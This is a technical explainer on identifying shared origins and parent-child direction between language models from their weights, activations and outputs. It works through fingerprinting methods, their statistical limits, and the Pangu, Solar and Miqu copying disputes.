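They also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of the same depth and width. Llama 2 Chat scored 0.995 and Vicuna 0.996. Code Llama, which was trained on about half a trillion additional tokens, scored 0.336. In the text, all seven unrelated models score below 0.00005, while the results table lists OpenLLaMA at 0.0004, but both figures are far below Code Llama's. The formal evidence is much weaker than this gap suggests, because a comparison with seven unrelated models can give a p-value no lower than 1/8. The researchers tested no model trained on trillions of additional tokens, and Code Llama's score suggests that such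 a model could be hard to recognise.

### Comparing activations

Other fingerprints compare the internal activations that two models produce for the same texts. These don't need matching weight shapes, but they have a similar problem to output comparisons, because models that learn from similar data come to represent it in similar ways.

Tang and colleagues compared seven unrelated models using the corrected form of CKA and found similarities from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. The average fell to 0.46 when they gave the same designs random weights, so training accounted for much of the resemblance. They then tested three activation fingerprints on 672 unrelated pairs, counting scores of 0.5 or more as related. REEF wrongly classed all the pairs as related, CREF 97.9% and AttnDiff 71.4%. A higher cut-off might have helped AttnDiff, whose related pairs averaged 0.988 and unrelated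 pairs 0.751. REEF has a more basic problem, because unrelated models can score higher than related ones. In a smaller test with the corrected formula, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.685 against an unrelated Qwen2.5 model and 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version.

The paper's own method, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the activations instead of comparing the activations themselves. For 200 short texts, it records the size of each layer's change relative to its input, how that size differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activation has moved from its starting point. It classified all 672 unrelated and 98 related pairs correctly at the same cut-off. These pairs come from only seven model families, which give 21 combinations of two unrelated families.

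*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), which studies biases that exist before training and persist through it, suggests that a fingerprint could identify a model's random initial weights. This could link models that share a seed even if they were trained on different data.

### How much the perfect scores prove

The methods differ in what they require, and their test sets differ even more:

| Method | Runs the models? | Different depth or width? | Test pairs, related and unrelated | Unrelated origins tested |
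|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up matching, Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 69 and 141 | 6 base models |
| AWM, Zeng and colleagues | No | Yes | 60 and 90 | 20 models |
| GhostSpec, Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | 63 in total, then 8 and 4 | Mostly compared with 2 base models |
| Centred signatures, Thakur and Khoury | No | No | 21 and 24 small models, 3 and 7 public models | 3 small base models, 7 public models |
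| TrFP, Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 98 and 672 | 7 families |

Every method in the table separated its main test pairs perfectly, except GhostSpec on its 63 pairs. A perfect result on a small test set is still compatible with a substantial error rate. If a method raises no false alarms in 90 independent trials, the upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is about 3% at the 95% confidence level. The limit is 12% for 24 trials and 35% for seven. The real uncertainty is greater, because pairs that share a model are not independent trials. The wide gaps between related and unrelated scores suggest that the true rates are much lower, but the number of correct answers isn't enough to determine how much lower.

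Even a rate of 3% would be far too high for large searches. The test sets also overlap heavily. Llama 2 7B and its fine-tunes appear in the experiments on all five methods, so the methods' agreement on those models is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be.

There is less evidence about retraining a model specifically to escape detection. Wang and colleagues report that they could not change a small Llama model's singular values much without harming its performance, but they give no figures. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury lowered a descendant's score to the level of unrelated models with a 1.5% loss in performance. Pushing it reliably below that level led to a 12% loss. Neither result is much evidence of what a determined attempt on a full-sized model could achieve.

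An auditor can compensate for some of these gaps by building a baseline for the specific case. If the suspected child is a pruned 1B model and the suspected parent is an 8B model, the most useful baseline comes from scoring other 1B models with documented, unrelated origins against the same parent.

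## Working out which of two related models came first

Tests of relatedness, weight distance and cosine similarity all give the same result when two models are swapped, so they can't show which came first. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) introduces a weight distance that works across different model designs, but it does not determine which model descends from which. Output similarity has the same limitation, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026), which also points out that direction matters for security because vulnerabilities pass from parent to child but not back.

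To work out which model came first, an auditor needs a measurement that differs between the two. Researchers have tried scores calculated from each model alone, but comparisons with a third model from the same family have worked better.

### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. For the weights w in one layer, with mean μ, it is

E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

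where E stands for the average over the layer. Ten weights, of which five are 1 and five are −1, have a kurtosis of 1. If eight of the ten are 0 and the other two are 1 and −1, the kurtosis is 5. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Horwitz and colleagues' method for drawing model family trees, MoTHer, uses the total kurtosis of a model's layers to decide which of two related models came first. They expect kurtosis to rise during general training, because a broad dataset requires the weights to take more varied values, including more outliers. Specialised training uses a narrower dataset that needs less variety, so they expect outliers to become rarer and kurtosis to fall. This intuition is unproven, but it matched their training runs. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis moved consistently in one direction for all their base models.

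The auditor therefore has to know what kind of training separates the two models. The parent should have higher kurtosis than its child after an ordinary fine-tune, but lower kurtosis after further general training. Horwitz and colleagues had to reverse their usual rule to get the right directions for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, because each version was a better general model than the one it came from. The choice of rule can be unclear, as with Code Llama, whose extra training was specialised in subject but very long.

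Kurtosis can also fail when the type of training is known. It stopped falling steadily when Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned image models at learning rates too high for training to succeed. In two of their five families of fully fine-tuned image models, it gave the wrong order for some pairs of models even though training had gone normally.

### Weight norm

The norm of a model's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, propose that the model with the lower norm is the parent. They prove that the norm grows during training in a simplified setting, a very wide network trained to minimise squared error.

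The proof ignores any overlap between the starting weights and the change that training makes, on the grounds that the starting weights are small and random. This is harder to justify for a fine-tune, which starts from fully trained weights. If the parent's weights are θ and fine-tuning adds u, then

‖θ + u‖² = ‖θ‖² + 2⟨θ, u⟩ + ‖u‖²

where ⟨θ, u⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose the parent has a norm of 100 and the update has a norm of 1. The last term adds 1 to the total. The middle term is 200 times the cosine between θ and u, so a cosine of −0.005 cancels the increase, and anything more negative gives the child the lower norm. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pushes the cosine in that direction. Yu and Wang extend their proof to weight decay only when it is weak.

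Yu and Wang tested the rule on 366 Stable Diffusion models and 95 Llama models from Hugging Face. It found the parent in 95% to 97% of pairs for three versions of Stable Diffusion and in 88.6% for Llama 2, but in only 58.0% for Llama 3, which is little better than guessing. They calculated the norm from only some of the weights and chose those weights using the known answers for a tenth of the models, which improved these results somewhat.

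They also trained a neural network to recognise parents and children, which raised the direction accuracy for Llama 3 to 80.0%. However, the same few parent models appeared in both its training and test data. It may have learned to recognise those particular parents, in which case it would be less accurate on a family it had never seen.

### Comparing both models with a third

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, add a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. For candidates A and B and witness V, the method has four steps:

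1. Subtract A's weights from B's and from V's. The results are the changes that lead from A to each of the other models.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of these two changes, which is the overlap at A.
3. Do the same starting from B, using the changes that lead to A and to V.
4. Name the model with the lower overlap as the parent.

The overlap at A is

⟨B − A, V − A⟩ / (‖B − A‖ × ‖V − A‖)

Li and colleagues calculate it separately for each matrix in the model's layers, then average the results. The method needs no prompts or training data.

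Comparing weights can distinguish a parent model from two of its children because developers who fine-tune the same parent for different purposes usually change its weights in unrelated directions. The changes from the parent to each child are therefore nearly perpendicular. The changes from one child to the parent and to the other child both include undoing the first child's fine-tuning, so they partly point the same way.

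Suppose a model has only two weights. The parent is at (0, 0), the child at (1, 0) and the witness at (0, 1). The changes from the parent to the other two models are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally long and perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The changes from the child to the other two are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The parent has the lower cosine, so the rule correctly identifies it as the parent.

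Real updates can overlap and differ in length. Let ρ be the cosine between the child's update and the witness's, and let λ be the length of the child's update divided by the length of the witness's. The overlap at the parent is then ρ, and the overlap at the child is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

Li and colleagues prove that the child scores higher than the parent exactly when ρ < λ/2, provided the two updates do not lie along the same line. The rule fails if the updates are too similar, or if the child's update is too small compared with the witness's. For example, if λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, then ρ is above the limit of 0.25. The parent scores 0.30 and the child scores 0.2/√0.95 ≈ 0.21, so the rule misidentifies the child as the parent.

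For a single matrix, the condition has a geometric meaning, although the paper does not put it this way. The three models form a triangle, and the larger of two angles in a triangle is opposite the longer side. The candidate with the lower overlap has the larger angle, so it is closer to the witness. Distance to a third model can therefore indicate which candidate came first. In the example where the rule fails, the parent is at a distance of 1 from the witness and the child at only 0.97.

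Ritch ran a related test with Spanner, checking whether a model was closer to each of two descendants than the descendants were to each other. This held for 74.5% of 165 triples in one collection and 79.1% of 450 in another. These percentages are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' because the test is stricter than their rule, requiring two comparisons to hold at once, and because Spanner measures distance differently.

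### Witnesses that give the wrong answer

The result reverses if the witness descends from the child. If the parent is again at (0, 0) and the child at (1, 0), but the witness is a further fine-tune of the child at (1, 1), the overlap is 0.71 at the parent and 0 at the child, so the rule picks the child. The rule finds whichever candidate the witness's branch connects to, and that candidate is the parent only if the witness does not descend from the child.

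The weights of three models may not be enough to tell a parent with two children from a chain of three generations, because both can produce the same pairwise distances. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that weight distance often fails to distinguish the two patterns. An auditor therefore needs outside knowledge of where the third model came from.

Li and colleagues list 73 language-model cases in which the rule chose the wrong parent. Six involve three preference-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose updates have cosines of 0.9999 or more, so the models are nearly identical. Two more involve OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT. The dataset treats both as direct children of Qwen3-8B, but their updates have a cosine of 0.9985, and their names suggest that one was a stage in making the other.

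Many of the remaining failures involve a child that barely differs from its parent. One fine-tune of SmolLM2-135M changed so little that the witnesses' updates were about 8,800 to 114,000 times larger than its own. When a witness's update is 100,000 times larger than the child's, a cosine above 0.000005 between them reverses the answer.

### Accuracy on 16 model families

The main test covered 176 language models in 16 families, with base models from GPT-2 (124 million weights) to Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each family had one base and 7 to 14 fine-tunes. Li and colleagues ran the older rules on the same models, but left out Yu and Wang's trained detector. They also tried a version of their own method that uses an SVD to find the 16 strongest directions of each change and compares only those.

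| Method | Correct parent in a pair | Correct base in a family |
|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap, cosine | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Witness Overlap, SVD | 93.5% | 100% |
| Smallest average distance to the others | not tested | 81.3% |
| Lower norm | 76.9% | 18.8% |
| Kurtosis (MoTHer) | 74.4% | 18.8% |

The figures for pairs use one witness per decision. Models trained with preference tuning or reinforcement learning were harder for every method than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. On these harder models, kurtosis was right 53.3% of the time, the norm rule 66.7%, and the cosine version of Witness Overlap 91.4%.

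Using more witnesses removes most of the errors. When Li and colleagues averaged the cosine scores over three witnesses, accuracy rose to 97.9%, and with every available witness it reached 99.4%, or one mistake in 160 pairs. The SVD version made no mistakes. A near-duplicate or an unusually large update has less influence when it is one of several witnesses, so an auditor should use every available witness.

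To find the base of a family, the method treats each model in turn as the possible root, averages its overlap over all pairs of other models, and picks the model with the lowest average. The cosine version found 15 of the 16 bases and the SVD version found all 16. A score of 16 out of 16 is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%, at the 95% confidence level.

The norm rule is far worse at identifying a base than at ordering a pair of models, because it identifies the base correctly only if the base has a lower norm than every one of its descendants. If a rule orders each pair correctly 77% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank a base with ten descendants below all of them about 7% of the time.

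Li and colleagues also tested smaller collections of other models. The cosine version was right on every pair in four families of models that handle both images and text, and on 85% of pairs in five families of image generators.

The family labels come from model cards and metadata on Hugging Face, which can be wrong. Ritch's distance was inconsistent with 2 of the 101 declared parents he checked. Such errors probably matter less for working out direction than for identifying the exact parent. A fine-tune listed under Llama 3 8B may really descend from another fine-tune, but it almost certainly came after Llama 3 8B. The larger limitation is that nearly every pair in the test consisted of a well-known base and one of its descendants, so the results are much weaker evidence about pairs of obscure models in the middle of a family tree.

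### Telling a parent and child from two siblings

The direction rule always picks one model as the parent, even when the two models are siblings. The scores can help separate these cases. Three siblings with perpendicular, equally long updates have an overlap of 0.5 at each model, whereas a parent and child, with the child's sibling as the witness, have overlaps of 0 at the parent and 0.71 at the child. Li and colleagues therefore treat the pair as siblings if the lower of the two scores is above a threshold.

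The threshold was set on 15 families and tested on the remaining one, with each family held out in turn. The cosine version had an AUC of 0.898 and a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type of pair) of 82.4%, compared with 68.6% for the SVD version. An auditor who has only two related models must identify the type of pair before working out which model came first, so the 95.3% figure overstates how often the whole procedure would succeed.

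A chain of fine-tunes is easier to put in order if the base is known. Li and colleagues trained five chains of three successive fine-tunes. For each fine-tune, they measured how closely the direction back to the base matched the directions to the other two fine-tunes. Later models should score higher because returning to the base and returning to an earlier fine-tune undo some of the same training. If the three updates were perpendicular and equally long, the average scores would be 0, 0.35 and 0.70, from first to last. The method ordered all five chains correctly, but they all used the same three datasets in the same order.

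### Pruning, compression and tampering

Changes that affect only the child usually do little harm to accuracy and can improve it. Li and colleagues added random noise to fine-tunes of GPT-2. When the noise was ten times as large as the original update, accuracy with one witness rose from 87.8% to 100%, because the noise moves the child away from the witness without moving the parent. Compressing only the child to 8-bit weights also raised accuracy, from 94.0% to 99.25% across five families.

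A change that all the descendants share can lead the rule to select the child as the parent. When the researchers set the smallest 30% of weights to zero in every GPT-2 fine-tune but not in GPT-2 itself, accuracy with one witness fell to 17.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Pruning had changed every descendant in nearly the same way, bringing them closer to one another than to the base. An alignment stage that the siblings share but the candidate parent lacks could cause the same error if it changed the weights more than their separate fine-tuning did. The SVD version was more accurate under light pruning, scoring 77.8% against 53.3% when 10% of the weights were removed, but it also fell below 50% at 30%.

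Li and colleagues did not test deliberate tampering. Someone might be able to pass off a child as the parent without altering either model. They could fine-tune the child again and present the result as an independent third model for comparison, which would reverse the answer. In a contested case, neither party should supply the third model.

### When to give no answer

Li and colleagues advise against giving a direction when no third model from the family is available. The auditor should also abstain in several other situations, which follow from the method's condition and its failures:

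- The two models may be unrelated. The supervised fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B looks like a child of the main released base model, but *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found that the two did not even share starting weights. The real parent was a checkpoint published only on a side branch of the repository.
- Both candidates have high overlap scores, which suggests that they are siblings.
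- The only witness may descend from one of the candidates, or is nearly a copy of one.
- The candidates are almost identical, so a slight similarity between updates could decide the result.
- The two scores are close together, or different witnesses give different answers. Li and colleagues set no minimum gap between the scores, so the auditor would have to choose one using families with known histories.
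- The matrices no longer line up, for example because someone has removed or reordered hidden units.

The search for a family's base needs similar caution because it always returns one of the models it is given. If the true base was never released, the result will be a descendant.

If the weights are unavailable, Ogawa and colleagues' method can instead use the probabilities the models assign to given texts, provided those can be obtained. The method identified the correct parent 74% of the time in small test trees when the researchers had the fine-tuning examples.

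Upload dates can also help. "We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models" found that the earlier upload was higher in the family graph in 99.73% of over 400,000 documented relationships. That is more accurate than Witness Overlap with a single witness, but an upload date records when someone published a model, not when they trained it. If a company publishes a parent only after a child has appeared, the dates will give the wrong order.

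## Weighing a claim that one model was copied from another

In January 2024 someone leaked Miqu-70B, a language model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon acknowledged that the company had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Because the relationship is known, the case shows what strong evidence from weights looks like.

Zhu and colleagues tested the pair and got a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, compared with 0.571 for Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B and 0.539 for Palmyra-Fin-70B, from the company Writer. The latter two have the same design as Llama 2 70B but a separate origin.

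These two controls show that neither a shared design nor a shared developer produces a match. They could not have justified the tiny p-value by themselves, because a given pair out of three will rank first by chance a third of the time. The result is strong because of the proof behind the test, and the controls check that nothing in the models or the software undermines it. The accusations against Huawei and Upstage described below relied on similarity scores that have no such proof, so judging them depended on knowing how unrelated models score.

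The match is not evidence of wrongdoing by Mistral, because Llama 2's licence lets other developers train and distribute new versions of the model, subject to conditions.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Each layer of such a model contains several parallel blocks and uses only some of them for each token. Four days later a group calling itself Honest AGI posted a paper on GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had built the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and training it further, instead of training a model from scratch.

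Their statistic uses only the spread of the weights in each layer:

1. In every layer, calculate the standard deviation of the entries in each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output).
2. For each type of matrix, put the results in layer order to form a curve, and rescale the curve to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves.

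Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, or 66 pairs, and most of the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. But correlations between models within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The top of that range is close to the Pangu figure, so a high score might reflect a similar design and training recipe. Yoon and colleagues themselves suggest that the curves capture architecture as well as training history.

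The researchers also calculated p-values for the correlations. An ordinary p-value tests whether the true correlation is zero, but rejecting zero is not evidence of copying here, because unrelated models usually have a positive correlation too. For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers and so gives 48 points, a correlation of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.0003, even though 0.5 is typical of the pairs in the paper.

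A shared trend with depth could produce such correlations. Suppose the spread of the weights in six successive layers is 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 in one model and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 in another. The first sequence rises exactly where the second stays flat, yet their correlation is 0.85 because both rise overall.

Later tests of the statistic have had mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein report that it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that it "saturates at high values" for models of independent origin. Both results can be right if unrelated models score high and related ones score even higher, but then the verdict depends heavily on the tester's choice of cut-off. In the 2026 paper, nine known fine-tunes all scored at least 0.998 against their bases, well above Pangu's 0.927.

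Long retraining could explain the lower score. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and none of the known cases Yoon and colleagues used for validation was documented as having that much further training. Most were ordinary fine-tunes. The closest parallel was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint survives 13 trillion tokens of training, but their only evidence for this is Pangu, so the argument is circular.

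*LLM-Fingerprint* is a copy of the group's web page that the GitHub user sweetsky123 uploaded after the original disappeared. The page extends the comparison to normalization weights and to the bias terms of the query, key and value matrices, which are constants that a layer adds after multiplying. Earlier Qwen generations had these bias terms, while most other open models had dropped them, but any developer could copy this design choice from public documents. The similar shape of the bias curves, including a spike in the early layers, is more suggestive. But this comparison applies the same statistic to more parts of the same two models, so it could fail for the same reasons. The page also mentions messages from supposed Huawei insiders, whose identities the group could not confirm.

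Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to a line in Huawei's code that, according to TMTPost, read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) quotes the lab's explanation that some basic components used open-source code, with the copyright notices that the licences require. This plausibly explains the notice, since developers can reuse a model's code without using its weights, but it does not explain the correlation.

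Nobody has publicly settled the dispute. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before they could compare it with scores for unrelated pairs, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. The evidence justified further investigation but did not establish that Huawei had copied the weights.

### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

The second dispute began on 1 January 2026 and was largely over by 3 January. Upstage, a South Korean company, had built Solar Open 100B for a government project that required each team to train its own model from scratch. Five teams were taking part, and the government was about to eliminate one. Seok-hyun Ko, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed publicly that Solar was a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

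Ko's evidence was the cosine similarity of the two models' normalization weights. A normalization layer rescales the list of numbers passing through a model, then multiplies each number by its own learned weight. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports a similarity of 96.8% in certain parts of the model.

Upstage held a public verification session in Seoul the next day. Digital Today reports that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online. Sung Hoon Kim, Upstage's chief executive, showed training logs and checkpoints, and argued that normalization weights look similar in any two language models. He also answered two other points:

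- The two models' vocabularies shared about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar's 196,000. Kim said that models of the same family usually share more than 70%.
- Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase in its inference code, the code that runs the finished model. Kim said the licence allowed this, and that the company had corrected the wording of its attribution.

The vocabulary figure is weak evidence of independence. The same 80,000 tokens are about 53% of GLM's 150,000, and someone who copies a model can replace its vocabulary, as Pangu's accusers alleged Huawei had done. The disputed normalization weights were only 0.0004% of the model, and comparing them gives no information about the rest. Kim was therefore also wrong to conclude from that small share that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. His argument about why normalization weights look alike was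 much stronger.

### Why normalization weights look alike

Normalization weights usually start at 1, and most stay positive during training. Cosine similarity depends on the direction of the whole vector, so two lists of similar positive numbers get a high score even if the variation in one list is unrelated to the variation in the other.

Take two lists of four weights:

a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)
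b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 4.00. The squared entries of each list add up to 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99.

Each list has a mean of 1. Subtracting it leaves

a − 1 = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)
b − 1 = (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1)

The products of matching entries are now 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0. The cosine similarity after subtracting the means, or Pearson correlation, is therefore 0. The vector (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1), which reverses each of a's deviations from its mean, has a raw cosine similarity of 0.98 with a but a correlation of −1.

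More generally, suppose two uncorrelated lists have the same mean m and the same standard deviation s. Their raw cosine similarity is

m² / (m² + s²)

When the standard deviation is 23% of the mean, this gives 0.95. The score therefore mostly measures how small the variation is compared with the mean.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later reached the same conclusion in a re-analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The paper calculated both scores for the original pair and added the controls that the first analysis lacked: INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to either model.

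| Pair | Raw cosine similarity | After subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM (disputed) | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 (fine-tune) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The unrelated Phi model had a higher raw score against GLM than Solar did, which alone discredits the original argument. The corrected scores are also what chance would produce, since the correlation between two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers is typically within about 0.016 of zero.

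Sionic AI also checked whether each Solar layer resembles its GLM counterpart more than it resembles the other GLM layers, as it should if Solar had inherited them. Matching layers were only slightly more similar, with an average raw similarity of 0.950 against 0.940 for mismatched ones, or 0.013 against 0.011 after subtracting the means. The company then checked whether INTELLECT-3's developers had frozen the normalization weights, in which case a perfect match would not show how well these weights survive training. They had not, since training changed over 90% of these weights in the first three layers, though under 10% from layer 13 onwards.

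The corrected result is evidence against ordinary fine-tuning from GLM, but it can't rule out every form of copying. Reordering the model's shared coordinates would also bring the correlation down to about zero, and the only related model used as a control was a fairly light fine-tune. Sionic AI therefore concludes that normalization weights alone cannot settle the question. The positive evidence that Upstage itself trained Solar came from the company's training records.

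Ko apologised on 3 January for making the claim without first doing further internal checks and cross-verification. South Korea's science minister, Baek Kyunghoon, said that Upstage had presented evidence based on data, and he welcomed the public scrutiny.

### Claims based on outputs alone

When a model is available only as an online service, outsiders can't examine its weights, so they have to compare outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares 165 such services by how often each gives particular one-token answers. It found a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507. Comparing a model with itself gave a median distance of 0.140, so the test could not tell the two services apart.

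This is stronger evidence than a general resemblance, because the distance is far below the range for different models. But it doesn't identify the weights behind the service. The method has an equal error rate of 7.3%, so at one cut-off it wrongly accepts 7.3% of different-model pairs and wrongly rejects the same share of genuine matches. At that cut-off, comparing one model with the other 164 would produce about 12 false matches.

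*One Token Is Enough* also shows that comparing outputs can suggest the wrong family. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 is a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. To test the Palmyra finding further, an independent auditor would need access to the weights that Writer serves.

### An order of proof

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. The order below suits that priority because checks that can quickly refute a weak claim come before those that need the accused developer's help.

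1. Score unrelated controls. They should match the disputed models in size and design, and if possible in training recipe, and the accuser should also score at least one known derivative. A single unrelated pair that scores as high as the disputed pair shows that the score can't prove copying, as Phi did in the Solar case. Lower-scoring controls give weaker support: if the disputed pair beats 19 comparable unrelated pairs, chance alone would produce that result up to one time in 20. The accuser should fix the choice of statistic and controls before looking at the disputed pair. Otherwise it is too easy to keep trying statistics until one looks suspicious.

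2. Use a second method that would fail for different reasons. Sionic AI suggests two established fingerprints, HuRef and REEF, but neither is safe by itself. REEF failed on every unrelated pair in the tests by Tang and colleagues. *SELF* (2025) shows that an accuser can manipulate HuRef by choosing the input tokens, and uses this to make the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look highly similar to Llama 2 7B without changing either model. A test on hidden-unit order is a better choice where the designs allow it, because its false-alarm rate is known. For any method that needs inputs, a neutral party should choose them.

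Behaviour can provide a second line of evidence if it depends on something that only one developer had. In 2024 investigators showed that a project called Llama3-V had copied a model from the MiniCPM series. Zhang and Goldstein describe how the investigators asked for the modern equivalents of rare characters from ancient Chinese oracle bones. A shared ability to read such characters is much harder to explain by chance than similar answers to ordinary questions.

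3. Establish direction. A match alone can't do this, so the accuser needs a comparison with a third model or reliable dates. Public release dates favoured the accusers' account in the Pangu case, since Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 in 2024, although such dates are not proof.

4. Ask for training records. The most useful are checkpoints that go back to the random starting weights. A developer could fabricate a log, but a series of checkpoints has to lead to the released weights. Because a model's initial fingerprint persists through training, as *Transformers Are Born Biased* found, an auditor can test whether the earliest and final checkpoints belong together. The auditor should also compare the earliest checkpoint with the alleged parent. Records that begin partway through would fit equally well if the company had started from someone else's model and then trained it for a long time. A refusal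 to share records is not proof of copying, because they may contain trade secrets, but a neutral auditor could inspect them in confidence.

5. Read the licence terms. These determine whether copying would have broken any rule, and which one. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial derivatives if the developer keeps the required notices. Even if Huawei had started from it, the more serious charge would have been that it falsely described the model as trained from scratch. Zhipu AI released GLM-4.5-Air under the similarly permissive MIT licence. A derivative of it would have broken the South Korean project's rules, whatever the licence allowed.

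An accuser should also word the finding no more strongly than the evidence allows. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model, and prints the scores of unrelated pairs beside the result. If nobody has established which model was derived from the other, even this wording is slightly too strong, and "share a common origin" would be more accurate.

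### What shared weights do not settle

A match between weights does not show whether the developer had consent. Two companies may have a private agreement that allows one to train from the other's model, or both may have licensed the same model from a third. The auditor has to ask the parties and read their contracts to find out.

A match also does not establish a breach of licence. That depends on which version of the model the developer used, the terms that applied to it, and whether the developer met conditions such as attribution. A missing notice may be a breach that the developer can easily correct. Similar code is a separate issue, since code and weights may come under different licences. Huawei and Upstage both acknowledged using open-source code but denied using another company's weights.

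Weight tests don't detect distillation, so evidence that a developer violated terms of service by training on another model's answers would have to come from training data, access logs or outputs. A developer may also say that a model is "only distilled" when it also started from the teacher's weights. A weight match would contradict that claim, but it would not show how much of the model's ability came from the inherited weights and how much from later training.

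## Building a family tree for a collection of models

Testing whether pairs of models share an origin is not enough to build a family tree. In a family of 20 models, all 190 pairs share an origin, but only 19 are parent and child if every model except the base has a single parent. Horwitz and colleagues designed MoTHer to identify those direct links for a whole collection at once, using only the models' weights.

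### How MoTHer chooses the links

The method has four steps:

1. Sort the models into families. Standard clustering software groups models whose weights are close together, and the later steps treat each group separately.
2. Measure the distance between every two models in a family. For full fine-tunes, this is the Euclidean distance between matching weight matrices, averaged over the layers. For LoRA fine-tunes, it is the rank of the difference between matching matrices, taken from the layer where that rank is highest.
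3. Set a cost for every possible arrow. An arrow costs the distance between its two models, plus a penalty if it runs against the direction that kurtosis suggests. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance.
4. Find the cheapest set of arrows that gives one model no parent and every other model exactly one, with no loops.

Distance is a good guide to direct links because the changes from successive fine-tunes accumulate. In a test family of 21 models, the distance between two models correlated at 0.99 with the number of links separating them. Kurtosis is a less dependable guide to direction, so MoTHer penalizes links whose direction conflicts with kurtosis instead of forbidding them. Horwitz and colleagues got almost the same results with any penalty multiplier between 0 and 5.

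Checking every possible tree would take far too long, since 21 models can form about 3 × 10²⁶ of them. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm avoids this and still finds the tree whose arrows have the lowest total score. It first chooses the lowest-scoring arrow into each model. If some of these arrows form a loop, it treats the loop as a single unit and finds where breaking it would raise the total least.

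### A worked example

Suppose a base model P has two LoRA children, A with an adapter of rank 8 and B with an adapter of rank 16. A has a child, C, with an adapter of rank 4. If the adapters act in independent directions, the ranks along a path add up. C therefore differs from P by a matrix of rank 12, and from B by one of rank 28.

The average over the whole 4 by 4 table of distances, counting each model's distance to itself as zero, is 11.5. The penalty is 0.3 times that, or 3.45. If kurtosis is highest in P and falls in the order A, B, C, the arrows cost:

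| Pair | Distance | First model as parent | Second model as parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4 | 4 | 7.45 |
| P and A | 8 | 8 | 11.45 |
| P and C | 12 | 12 | 15.45 |
| P and B | 16 | 16 | 19.45 |
| A and B | 24 | 24 | 27.45 |
| B and C | 28 | 28 | 31.45 |

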